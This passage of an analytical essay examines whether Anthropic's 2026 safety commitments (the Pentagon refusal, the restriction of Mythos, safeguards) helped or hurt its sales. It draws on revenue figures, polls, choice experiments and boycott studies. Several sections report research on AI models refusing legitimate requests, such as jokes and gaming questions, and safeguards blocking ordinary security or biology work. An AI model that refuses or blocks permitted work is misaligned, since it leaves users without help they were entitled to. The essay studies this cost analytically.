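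Agents are a better explanation. An AI agent that fixes a bug may call the model dozens of times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests, so a firm's bill can multiply while its number of users stays the same. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The claim is secondhand, but a mistake of that size would equal 4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. A 1% or 2% rise or fall caused by a safety commitment could easily go unnoticed in revenue this erratic.

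### A few large accounts

Customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September supplied 74% of revenue. There were more than 11,900 of them, and they spent an average of about $2.2 million each. The roughly 40 million smaller customers spent an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year on Claude's $20 monthly plan or a few months of heavier use. Sacra also reports that 79% of revenue came from usage-based payments and 21% from subscriptions, but this split does not separate businesses from consumers, because companies buy subscriptions for their staff and individual developers pay by usage.

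Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of around $1.7 billion each. That is many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. These customers' views may therefore matter more to Anthropic's sales than those of millions of app users, but nothing public shows what the five think about surveillance or autonomous weapons.

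### The slower third quarter

Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Percentage growth was bound to slow at some point, since four quarters at the spring's pace would have multiplied revenue 35-fold, but a larger starting point does not explain the smaller dollar increase.

Price cuts account for some of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers would have used Claude just as much at the higher prices.

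Stronger competition probably mattered more. Sacra notes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. This fits Mowshowitz's explanation that customers disliked several Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. In mid-August, OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna third and Claude Opus 5 ninth by amount of text processed. That measure favors cheap models, so the ranking is weak evidence about spending.

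The refusal is a poor explanation for the slowdown, because growth was fastest in the months right after it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic is also a poor explanation, because it came only five days before the quarter ended. The June order to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a more plausible government cause, since it took Anthropic's strongest models off sale shortly before the quarter began. Fable's data-retention terms, the only item on Mowshowitz's list that came from a safeguard, are also a plausible cause, but no public data show how many firms avoided Fable because of them.

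Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, points to computing capacity that the company bought at short notice. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, explains that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and had to pay a premium because demand exceeded its plans. The loss therefore had little to do with safety, and even in a disappointing quarter customers wanted more of Claude than the company had prepared to supply.

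### Why firms choose a supplier

Spending data can show which AI company a business pays, but not why it chose that company. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices, tracks which of its American business customers pay for each AI service. According to Axios, more of them paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, two months after the refusal. The refusal may have contributed, but a steady rise that began long before February would also have put Anthropic ahead eventually.

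Ramp's sample covers tens of thousands of firms and records actual payments, which makes it better evidence than a survey. But the firms are all customers of one financial company, and young technology firms are probably overrepresented. A startup with one subscription counts as much as a bank that spends millions. Firms that buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud may not show up as Anthropic customers.

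The best-known surveys of why businesses choose particular AI models come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so gains if buyers believe Anthropic is winning. In late 2024 it asked 600 American IT decision-makers what motivates them to switch models. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and additional capabilities at 41%.

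The survey gives only weak support to Anthropic's claim that the market rewards safety. The four answers are within five percentage points of each other, and the margin of error for a random sample of 600 is about four points either way, so their order means little. The survey also combined security with safety, so a manager worried about leaked client records would have given the same answer as one worried about engineered viruses, and surely many more managers worry about leaked records. The survey took place more than a year before the Pentagon dispute.

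Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and concluded that they choose the best-performing model and seldom stay with an older one to save money. Only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. The sample is small, and technical leaders may care more about performance than a firm's lawyers do.

Price seems to have become more important since then. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that costs and trust matter to business buyers, and that Anthropic's usage limits had frustrated many customers. Those limits restrict how much work a customer can do, whatever the work is, so they are not safety measures,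 although frustrated customers may not care about the difference.

Firms also leave AI providers for reasons unrelated to safety commitments. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. That loss doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety commitments help or hurt its business.

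### The safety that businesses buy

Businesses that say they want safe AI usually mean a model that protects their data, behaves predictably and keeps them out of trouble with regulators. Anthropic sells this kind of safety in its plans for large organizations, which include security controls, administrative tools and rules for handling data. A limit on military use is separate from these features, and most firms don't benefit from it.

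| Commitment | Benefit to the buyer | Can the buyer check it? | Evidence of demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection | Its records stay private | Partly, through contracts and audits | Firms bargained hard over Fable's data terms |
| Predictable behavior | Fewer costly mistakes | Yes, by testing the model on its own work | Firms move work to models that perform better |
| Refusal to help attackers | Small, unless it would have been a target | Hardly | Mostly complaints about blocked work |
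| Limits on military use | None for most firms | Hardly | A few approve or object on principle |

The commitments can also conflict. Storing customers' data to detect misuse helps protect the public, but many firms objected to it, and they had alternatives. Sacra reports that American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on servers in the United States with no data retention. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a firm can use it without sending anything to Moonshot. A bank's privacy officer could consider that the safer choice, even if the model does less to prevent criminal use.

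This makes it risky to infer from a preference for "safe" suppliers that businesses also approve of the Pentagon refusal. A firm that sees Anthropic give up a government contract to keep a promise may still expect it to keep its promises about customer data too. The theory of costly signals allows for this, but no survey or spending data has isolated the effect. A firm could just as reasonably worry that a supplier with strong principles might object to something the firm does.

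### When safeguards block legitimate work

Even rare interruptions can raise a customer's costs as much as a substantial price increase would. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI task costs $5 and a safeguard wrongly stops 2% of tasks. If each stoppage takes a specialist half an hour, worth $50, the safeguard adds an average of $1 to the cost of each task, or 20%. If the developer then reduces stoppages by 60%, the added cost falls to 40 cents, or 8%.

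Calculations like this help explain why Anthropic advertised its September 2026 models partly on how rarely their safeguards would interfere. The largest announced reduction in interference was 85%, on medical and biology questions. That figure doesn't show how often the new safeguards still interfere. If the old ones stopped 20% of legitimate biology questions, the new ones would still stop 3%. The announced percentages also don't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition of harmful requests and how much from tolerating more risk.

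In the same week, OpenAI warned customers that safeguards on Astra might slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic has the stronger reputation for caution, but it promised less interference. The two announcements suggest that how much safeguards interfere depends heavily on what a model can do, since any developer whose model is good at finding security flaws has to worry about who is using it. If both leading companies interrupt the same customers, neither loses many of them to the other for that reason, but both could lose some to open-weight models, which a firm can run without outside safeguards.

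The burden is also very uneven. An accountant may never see a refusal, while a firm that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses, or a laboratory that studies pathogens, may see one every day. The problem would therefore look trivial in an average across all customers and enormous in an average across complaints. Estimating the revenue at stake would instead require comparing what security and biology firms spent before and after a change in the safeguards.

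### Sales lost and sales at risk

The clearest losses tied to the dispute were among defense contractors and partners. Anthropic's court evidence describes some that dropped Claude or looked into doing so. If the worry had spread widely among other firms, they would probably have become less willing to sign long contracts. But the revenue Anthropic had under contract and had not yet earned rose 28%, from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. There was therefore no general retreat, although sales grew faster than contracted revenue and some buyers may have hesitated.

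The same figures show that little keeps customers from leaving. The $13.8 billion is less than one quarter's revenue, while the company has $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. Fortune (2026) reported in June, during the standoff over Mythos and Fable, that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries. Such customers might like Anthropic's limits and still avoid a model that the US government can switch off.

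Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That comes to $1.7–2.3 billion, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Stricter enforcement could cost Anthropic roughly that much at most, if it caught every one of these customers and they all left.

Enforcing the safety rules would cost less than the estimate, because some customers would change their behavior and stay, and some breaches of commercial terms, such as unauthorized reselling, presumably have little to do with safety. But the estimate also means that Anthropic has been earning money from uses its own rules forbid. A company loses no money from a use restriction while customers ignore it, so anyone comparing companies by their published policies could badly misjudge how much those policies cost each company.

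### Mythos and the value of holding back

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model could find and exploit software flaws. In April 2026 the company gave selected organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing, and in June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a post on a personal blog, lists power, water and health care organizations among those added. The program was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers got an equally capable model.

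A company loses sales when it holds a product back, and it loses the most while competitors have nothing similar. Anthropic said in June that many other AI companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If the lead lasts nine months, each month of restriction uses up a ninth of the time Anthropic has to sell something nobody else has. Amodei listed the delay among the commercially costly things the company had done for safety.

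The restriction on Mythos may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company was short of computing capacity. To serve more Mythos customers, it would have had to take capacity from other customers or buy more at a premium. The same restriction would have cost more for a company with idle data centers.

Restricting Mythos may also have raised demand for it, because calling a model too dangerous for general sale suggests that it is very capable. A skeptic might suspect that Anthropic intended this effect. The reported use of Mythos by NASA and the National Security Agency is weak evidence that the restriction raised demand, since Anthropic gave some of that help for free and a powerful model would have attracted interest anyway. The number of organizations that joined Glasswing shows that they wanted the model, but it doesn't show whether the restriction made them want it more.

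By the autumn Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 was generally available with stronger safeguards, while customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences could apply for Mythos 5.1, which had different ones. This arrangement is meant to keep the protection while interrupting legitimate specialists less, and it replaces some refusals with an application process. If specialists who gained access to Mythos began to spend much more than similar firms that stayed on Fable, the difference would be a rough estimate of the sales lost to Fable's safeguards. The estimate would be too high if the keenest customers applied first.

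### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks, according to Nolan. It warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. According to Sacra, another drawback of the company's position is that stronger safeguards can limit where customers use a model or delay its release.

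The November amendment described how a safety limit could slow Anthropic's own research. Deutscher reports that the company was considering whether to require human review and approval of certain research tasks that its models now do on their own. Anthropic believes that its models will soon speed up AI development dramatically. If it is right, even a short delay for review at each step could put it behind a rival that required no review.

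Warnings like these help protect a company from lawsuits, and the company loses almost nothing by mentioning a danger that never occurs. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the danger is likely, and the warning's length is even weaker evidence.

The law also discourages understatement. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, go forward partly on that ground. When Anthropic wrote in its October 2026 prospectus that the dispute *could* lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, eight months had passed. If a large share of its business customers had already left over the dispute, that wording would have been legally risky. The prospectus is therefore modest evidence that the losses had been small up to then.

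Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus is biased the other way on one point, playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wanted to look as normal as possible. He also notes Anthropic's position that any slowdown in frontier AI development must be industry-wide, and that it will not slow down alone. If he is right, the prospectus overstates the dangers that outsiders pose to the business and understates the money the company might give up by choice, which investors have more reason to object to.

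Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers risks to shareholders at great length but contains little about risks to the public. This is what the law requires of a prospectus, but as a result a safeguard against a pandemic appears in it mainly as a source of expense, delay or avoided liability.

Anthropic's safety commitments did not put investors off. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced its shares at $83, raising about $79 billion before fees. Investors who expected the commitments to cost billions could still have bought at that price if they expected Claude's growth to bring in far more.

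## What surveys and experiments show about users' preferences

Sales depend on advertising, new products and habit as well as people's opinions of a safety commitment. Polls and experiments can measure those opinions more directly, though respondents rarely spend their own money. In polls, more Americans favor letting AI companies limit military use than oppose it. In experiments, users strongly dislike having a model refuse their own requests.

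### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults for its *Flash Survey* (2026) on 25 February, the day before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned the survey. Sixty-seven percent of respondents said that technology companies are responsible for limiting what customers do with their products, even against the government's wishes.

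Other pollsters asked about the dispute in early March, after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) gives results from a poll by YouGov and The Economist. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers a Change Research poll of 1,541 registered voters. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share who sided with company limits.

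| Poll | The two sides | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning Consult, 25 February | Companies may ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53–29 | 58% for limits | 43% for limits |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI tools any way it wants | 44–25 | 64–10 | 24–47 |
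| Change Research, 8–12 March | Anthropic, or Hegseth and the Department of War | 47–31 | 78–4 | 14–62 |

Supporters of company limits outnumbered opponents in all three polls, but between 18% and 31% of respondents took neither side. In Morning Consult's poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot. Most respondents may have gotten much of what they knew from the pollster's description, so small differences in wording could affect their answers a good deal.

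### How party and wording change the answers

Republicans were less likely to support company limits when the questions more closely matched the actual dispute. In Morning Consult's poll, 65% of Republicans agreed with the general statement about responsibility, but 43% supported limits when the alternative was full military access. In March, 24% supported limits on military use, and 14% sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. Democratic support stayed between 58% and 78%.

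The fall from 65% to 43% must come from the wording, because the same people answered both questions on the same day. The later falls could also reflect events, since Trump had by then ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and some Republicans probably took their view from him. A company that refuses a government demand can therefore expect less support from the president's party once the president has attacked it.

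This partisan split did not carry over to Anthropic's general reputation. In May, the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies, placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th. Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by 1 point, while OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans (Axios, 2026). Many Republicans who would side with Hegseth in a poll apparently did not think badly of Anthropic as a company. The ranking doesn't show whether the refusal helped, because Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026 and has no earlier score for comparison (The Washington Times, 2026).

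Answers to questions about surveillance are especially sensitive to wording. In a Morning Consult poll, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and 30% called it necessary for safety. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in late March, asked about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", which 45% favored and 44% opposed. Quinnipiac's wording includes a reason for the surveillance and doesn't mention that Americans might be its targets.

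A similar gap appeared within a single poll of 1,251 likely voters. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53% thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations. For analyzing citizens' personal data, 66% of voters and 52% of Republicans thought the government should not have this power. Demand Progress campaigns against warrantless surveillance and had an interest in the result, but its bias can't easily explain the difference between the two questions. Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on surveillance seems to have broader appeal.

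Support for AI limits is highest when polls ask about principles without mentioning drawbacks. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that 75% of adults want meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. The poll was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. But people who want human judgment in war may think that Congress or the military should ensure it, not a software supplier. Opposition to the weapons themselves is also lower. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons.

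ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) leads with the 67% figure. The 53% figure is a better guide to opinion on the Pentagon dispute because respondents had to weigh company limits against military access, but even then they did not have to give anything up. In another version of the question, Change Research offered a compromise between the company and the military. The compromise drew 23% of respondents, while 42% would let the company decide and 17% would let the military use the technology regardless.

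National polls may also overstate support among people who buy AI. YouGov found that people who expect AI to be bad for society favored company limits over unrestricted military use by 52% to 18%. Those who expect it to be good were divided, with 40% for limits and 45% for unrestricted use. Regular users, who made up 22% of the sample, were more likely to expect good effects than bad ones. If their views on military limits follow the same pattern, Anthropic's potential customers support those limits less than the public does.

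### What people say they would pay for

Choice experiments make people trade one feature against another. Researchers show each person pairs of imaginary products whose features and prices vary at random, and ask which one the person would choose. Over thousands of choices, they can estimate how much each feature raises the chance that people pick a product, and how much each extra dollar lowers it. The value of a feature is then

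value in dollars = effect of the feature on choice / effect of one dollar on choice.

In June 2026, Zou ran an experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). Each participant made six choices between two subscription plans, and could take neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company could read conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou, who works at a company called Profound, also asked participants the main reason for each choice.

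| Feature | Estimated value per month | Share of choices where it was the main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | | 38% |

By these estimates, a $20 plan without human review is as attractive as an $8.80 plan with it. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 to users for non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

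These features concern privacy and advertising. No published experiment appears to have measured how much users would pay for a safety commitment, such as a ban on military use or a safeguard against biological weapons, so its value relative to price or performance is unknown. The closest evidence is about trustworthiness labels and transparency. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) describes three studies in which a simple label certifying an AI system as trustworthy raised people's trust in it and their stated intention to use it. In an older experiment with 833 Japanese adults, described in Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), transparency about how an assistant makes decisions affected choices more than performance, monthly cost or energy use did. Such rankings depend on the range of options. For example, price will seem unimportant if the most expensive assistant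 costs only slightly more than the cheapest.

Zou's results suggest that some safety measures would make a product less attractive. To detect misuse, a company may need to store conversations and have staff read suspicious ones. Users who object to human review in general would probably object even if its purpose was to stop an attack. Businesses' complaints about Anthropic's data-retention rules suggest that such measures do conflict with what some customers want.

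The dollar values are probably too high, because nobody in the experiment had to pay. Each extra dollar lowered the chance that respondents would choose a plan by about 1 percentage point. If half of them would choose a $20 plan, raising its price by 10%, to $22, would lose about 4% of those buyers. In the card data that Egan and colleagues studied, a 10% price rise was estimated to lose 46% of paying users. If real buyers are more than ten times as sensitive to price as respondents were, but care about privacy as much, avoiding human review would be worth about $1 a month instead of $11.20. The comparison is rough, partly because real customers can fall back on a free plan and Zou's estimates exclude people who chose neither plan. Another reason for caution is that only 18% of Zou's respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% were concerned about how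 companies use their conversations.

Zou's survey provides a rough check on whether the refusal gave Anthropic a wider reputation for trustworthiness. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT and 66% placed it above Gemini, but most of these people had experience with Claude. Of those who knew about Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. The equivalent figures for non-users of ChatGPT and Gemini were 54% and 60%. So four months after the widely reported refusal, Claude was still less trusted than its larger rivals among people who had not tried it. There is no earlier survey for comparison, so trust in Claude might have been even lower without the refusal. Some of Claude's users may also have chosen it because they already trusted Anthropic.

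### When a model refuses the user's own request

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. After labeling 3,500 answers by hand, Pasch trained a program to identify refusals and separate ethical ones from those where the model lacked some ability, such as access to current prices. The program also identified answers that gave an ethical warning but still attempted the task.

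| Type of answer | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 36% | |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Users disliked ethical refusals more than refusals for lack of ability. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the request, an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a refusal for lack of ability. Pasch suggests that users may feel judged when they are told their request is inappropriate.

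Users were somewhat more accepting of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not. They won 15% when the request concerned illegal activity, but lost 34%. The rest were ties, perhaps often because both models had refused. Longer refusals also did better, which may mean users value an explanation or an alternative. But 70% of ethical refusals were of requests the tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the penalty may therefore reflect annoyance at mistaken refusals, which a better safeguard could avoid.

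Blind comparisons probably make refusals look more damaging than they are. The site hides the brand, so users can't take their trust in a company's judgment into account. It also shows a competing answer beside the refusal, whereas someone using a single chatbot may never learn that another model would have helped. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse less often or more tactfully.

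Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses records of ordinary conversations rather than side-by-side comparisons. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one later. Kireyev compared what users of 15 models did after a refusal with what they did after an answer. The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

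The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost none. Kireyev concludes that the harm from refusing depends on the users, so a company can't rely on a figure from someone else's product. Sending another message is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because a user may stop after getting all they needed or continue in order to get around a refusal. Kireyev thinks persistent retrying explains why refusals appeared to keep users talking in one group of GPT-3.5 conversations.

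Careful wording can reduce users' annoyance at refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users' actual motives, harmless or not, made hardly any difference to how they felt about a response.

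In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. Some versions explained that they lacked information or had found conflicting information. These explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

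These refusals were about missing knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence of how users react to safeguards. Participants did not consider the system's other answers more accurate when it sometimes refused. If safety refusals work the same way, a company can't count on users to see them as evidence that the rest of the product is reliable.

### Why people favor limits but dislike refusals

Someone can want AI companies to limit other people's requests and still resent having their own refused. Most poll questions on the dispute are about what the military may do, and a limit on military targeting doesn't affect someone who uses Claude to plan meals. A refusal denies users an answer they wanted, usually to protect somebody else.

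A person who supports a safeguard may still prefer a company without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard against biological weapons costs each user $1 a month in wrongly blocked requests, but is worth $5 a month to every member of the public if all companies adopt it. Each user is then $4 better off. But a user who switches to a company without the safeguard saves $1 and loses almost none of the protection, since one person's choice of chatbot hardly changes the risk of an attack. That person could sensibly vote for a law requiring the safeguard and still leave the only company that has it. This may partly explain why 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

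Differences between the people studied could also explain some of the conflict. Visitors to Chatbot Arena chose to go there and may enjoy testing what models will do, whereas pollsters try to represent all adults. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the same people's stated priorities can differ from how they rate answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people stated their priorities and then rated answers. On average, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100, below helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency. They then rated 29,347 answers without knowing how the researchers would later analyze the ratings.

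The researchers scored each response's text on features meant to reflect the qualities in the survey. People who gave a quality higher priority did not favor responses that scored higher on the matching feature. Features not covered by the survey, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely linked to ratings. However, people who valued a quality more tended to favor models that other participants saw as strong on it. If this pattern holds for safety, users may want a model that seems safe without thinking that refusals make it safe. That would suit a company whose safeguards prevent harm without users noticing them.

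None of these studies observed what people bought months later. A poll respondent who approves of Anthropic may never subscribe, and a user annoyed by a refusal may stay because Claude is the best model for their work. Still, the evidence gives some reason to expect consumers to react differently to limits on military use than to safeguards that interrupt their own work. Military limits don't directly affect them, so even mild approval could help sales, although Republicans might disapprove. Safeguards that interrupt their work inconvenience them, and the benefits to other people may not make up for that.

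How much business a company loses through a strict safeguard also depends on what its rivals refuse. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Chatbot Arena data to model how refusal policies affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If every developer had to follow the same refusal policy, proprietary models could win back some of those users. The analysis covers users' choices between answers, so it can't show how many would pay.

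## What longer-run studies of other markets show

Only about nine months have passed since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and there is no public data on how long the people who signed up for Claude in protest stayed. Researchers have tracked other companies for longer after customers started or stopped buying from them because of their values. In one case a jump in sales disappeared within three weeks, and in another the losses lasted most of a year, so a forecast for AI depends heavily on which case AI resembles.

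### Goya: three weeks of extra sales

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", buying Goya products to reward the company. Press coverage suggested that the boycott was winning. More than 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline and only 18 mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023).

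*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales instead rose 22% overall and 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but the increase was gone within three weeks. The study used the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought Goya at least once in 2019 or 2020, and compared sales with what Goya would normally have sold, allowing for the season, holidays, prices and the pandemic. Even three full weeks of a 22% increase would have added only about 1.3% to a year's sales (0.22 × 3/52).

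Most of Goya's existing customers stayed, and Latino households bought about as much as before. The buycott outweighed the boycott partly because only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya and could stop, which left far more who could start. In the first two weeks, 16.9% of Goya's buyers were buying it for the first time. A small supplier can gain many more customers from a political dispute than it can lose. Claude was in a similar position in February 2026, when ChatGPT had a far larger audience.

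In *Comment on “Frontiers”*, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) doubt that politics explains the whole rise in sales. Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with Goya products, which could have worked like a celebrity advertisement even on people who had no wish to reward the company. Unanue had also announced a large food donation at the same event, and a fundraising campaign collected $300,000 to buy Goya products for charity. Sales rose 9.2% even in heavily Democratic counties, which is easier to explain by publicity than by support for Trump. The same doubt applies to Claude, since the refusal put its name in the news for days.

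### Bud Light: losses that lasted

In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer, Dylan Mulvaney, on a social media promotion, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. Later that month Liaukonytė said that the boycotts she had studied grew and faded within two to three weeks, according to MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023). She added that this one might be worse because light beer is very easy to replace, and the Goya boycott had hurt easily replaced products, such as beans, more than Goya's adobo seasoning.

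The Bud Light boycott did last, at least through the end of 2023. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) used a panel of 150,000 households to compare the beer's sales with their levels and seasonal pattern in 2021 and 2022. Sales were about 28% lower in the first three months of the boycott and 32% lower in the last quarter of 2023. The comparison can't separate the boycott's effect from a decline that would have happened anyway, but a gradual decline could hardly explain such a large and sudden drop. Brauwelt, a brewing trade journal, put the brewer's lost revenue in 2023 at more than $1 billion.

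Several things could explain why Bud Light suffered and Goya did not. Among Bud Light's loyal customers, 15% moved most of their beer spending to another brand in the first three months, and more than half of those chose Coors or Miller, which taste much like Bud Light. People also drink beer in front of friends, who can see the label, but they can't see which brand of beans is in a stew. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) also points out that no buycott offset the Bud Light boycott.

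Liaukonytė and colleagues also stress politics. Bud Light sold about equally well in Republican and Democratic areas, so a stance on any divisive issue could offend many of its customers. Goya's experience weakens this explanation, because the company had the most Democratic customer base of 300 leading grocery brands and didn't drive those customers away when its chief executive praised Trump. A mismatch between a company's stance and its customers' politics seems to do lasting damage only when customers can also switch brands easily.

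In the first three months of the boycott, Bud Light's sales fell 32% in mostly Republican counties and 22% in mostly Democratic ones, but the gap later narrowed because the Democratic losses grew. Retailers and distributors had probably given the brand less shelf space, so people who didn't object to Bud Light saw less of it. AI models also reach users through other companies. If a software company replaces Claude with another model inside its product, all of its users switch, whatever they think of Anthropic. A defense contractor that drops Claude to protect its Pentagon work also switches its staff, and may not come back when the dispute ends.

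MASB's *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* argues that "boycott" is the wrong word, because boycotters have demands that a company can meet, while the drinkers who left Bud Light had stopped preferring the brand. If so, giving in would not have brought them back. An AI company that tries to win back offended customers by abandoning a safety commitment could also fail, and would lose the customers who had liked the commitment.

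### The average effect of taking a stance

The Goya and Bud Light cases attracted attention because they were dramatic, so neither is a good guide to what usually happens. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2024) examined 117 stances that companies took between 2011 and early 2022 on issues such as gun control, abortion and gay rights. They used payment-card data covering about a fifth of American consumer spending. They compared each company's sales with those of a weighted mix of other companies, choosing the weights so that the two had moved together for two years before the stance. The estimated effect is any gap that opened afterward.

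In their framework,

change in revenue = a × Σ (group's share of revenue × group's response if it hears of the stance),

where a is the share of consumers who hear of the stance and the sum runs over groups with different views. To compare stances, Conway and Boxell scaled the results to one that 25% of consumers hear about. They identified people with clear views from their donations to political and charitable causes.

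| Group | Change in spending in the first month | Afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All customers | +3% | Slightly positive, but not clearly different from zero |
| Donors who agreed with the stance | +19% | Gap between the two donor groups halved after ten months and was still there after two years |
| Donors who disagreed | −11% | As above |

Among people who had not donated, the differences were smaller and disappeared after about a year. This suggests that a company that takes a stance can keep some committed supporters for years, while most other customers return to their old habits.

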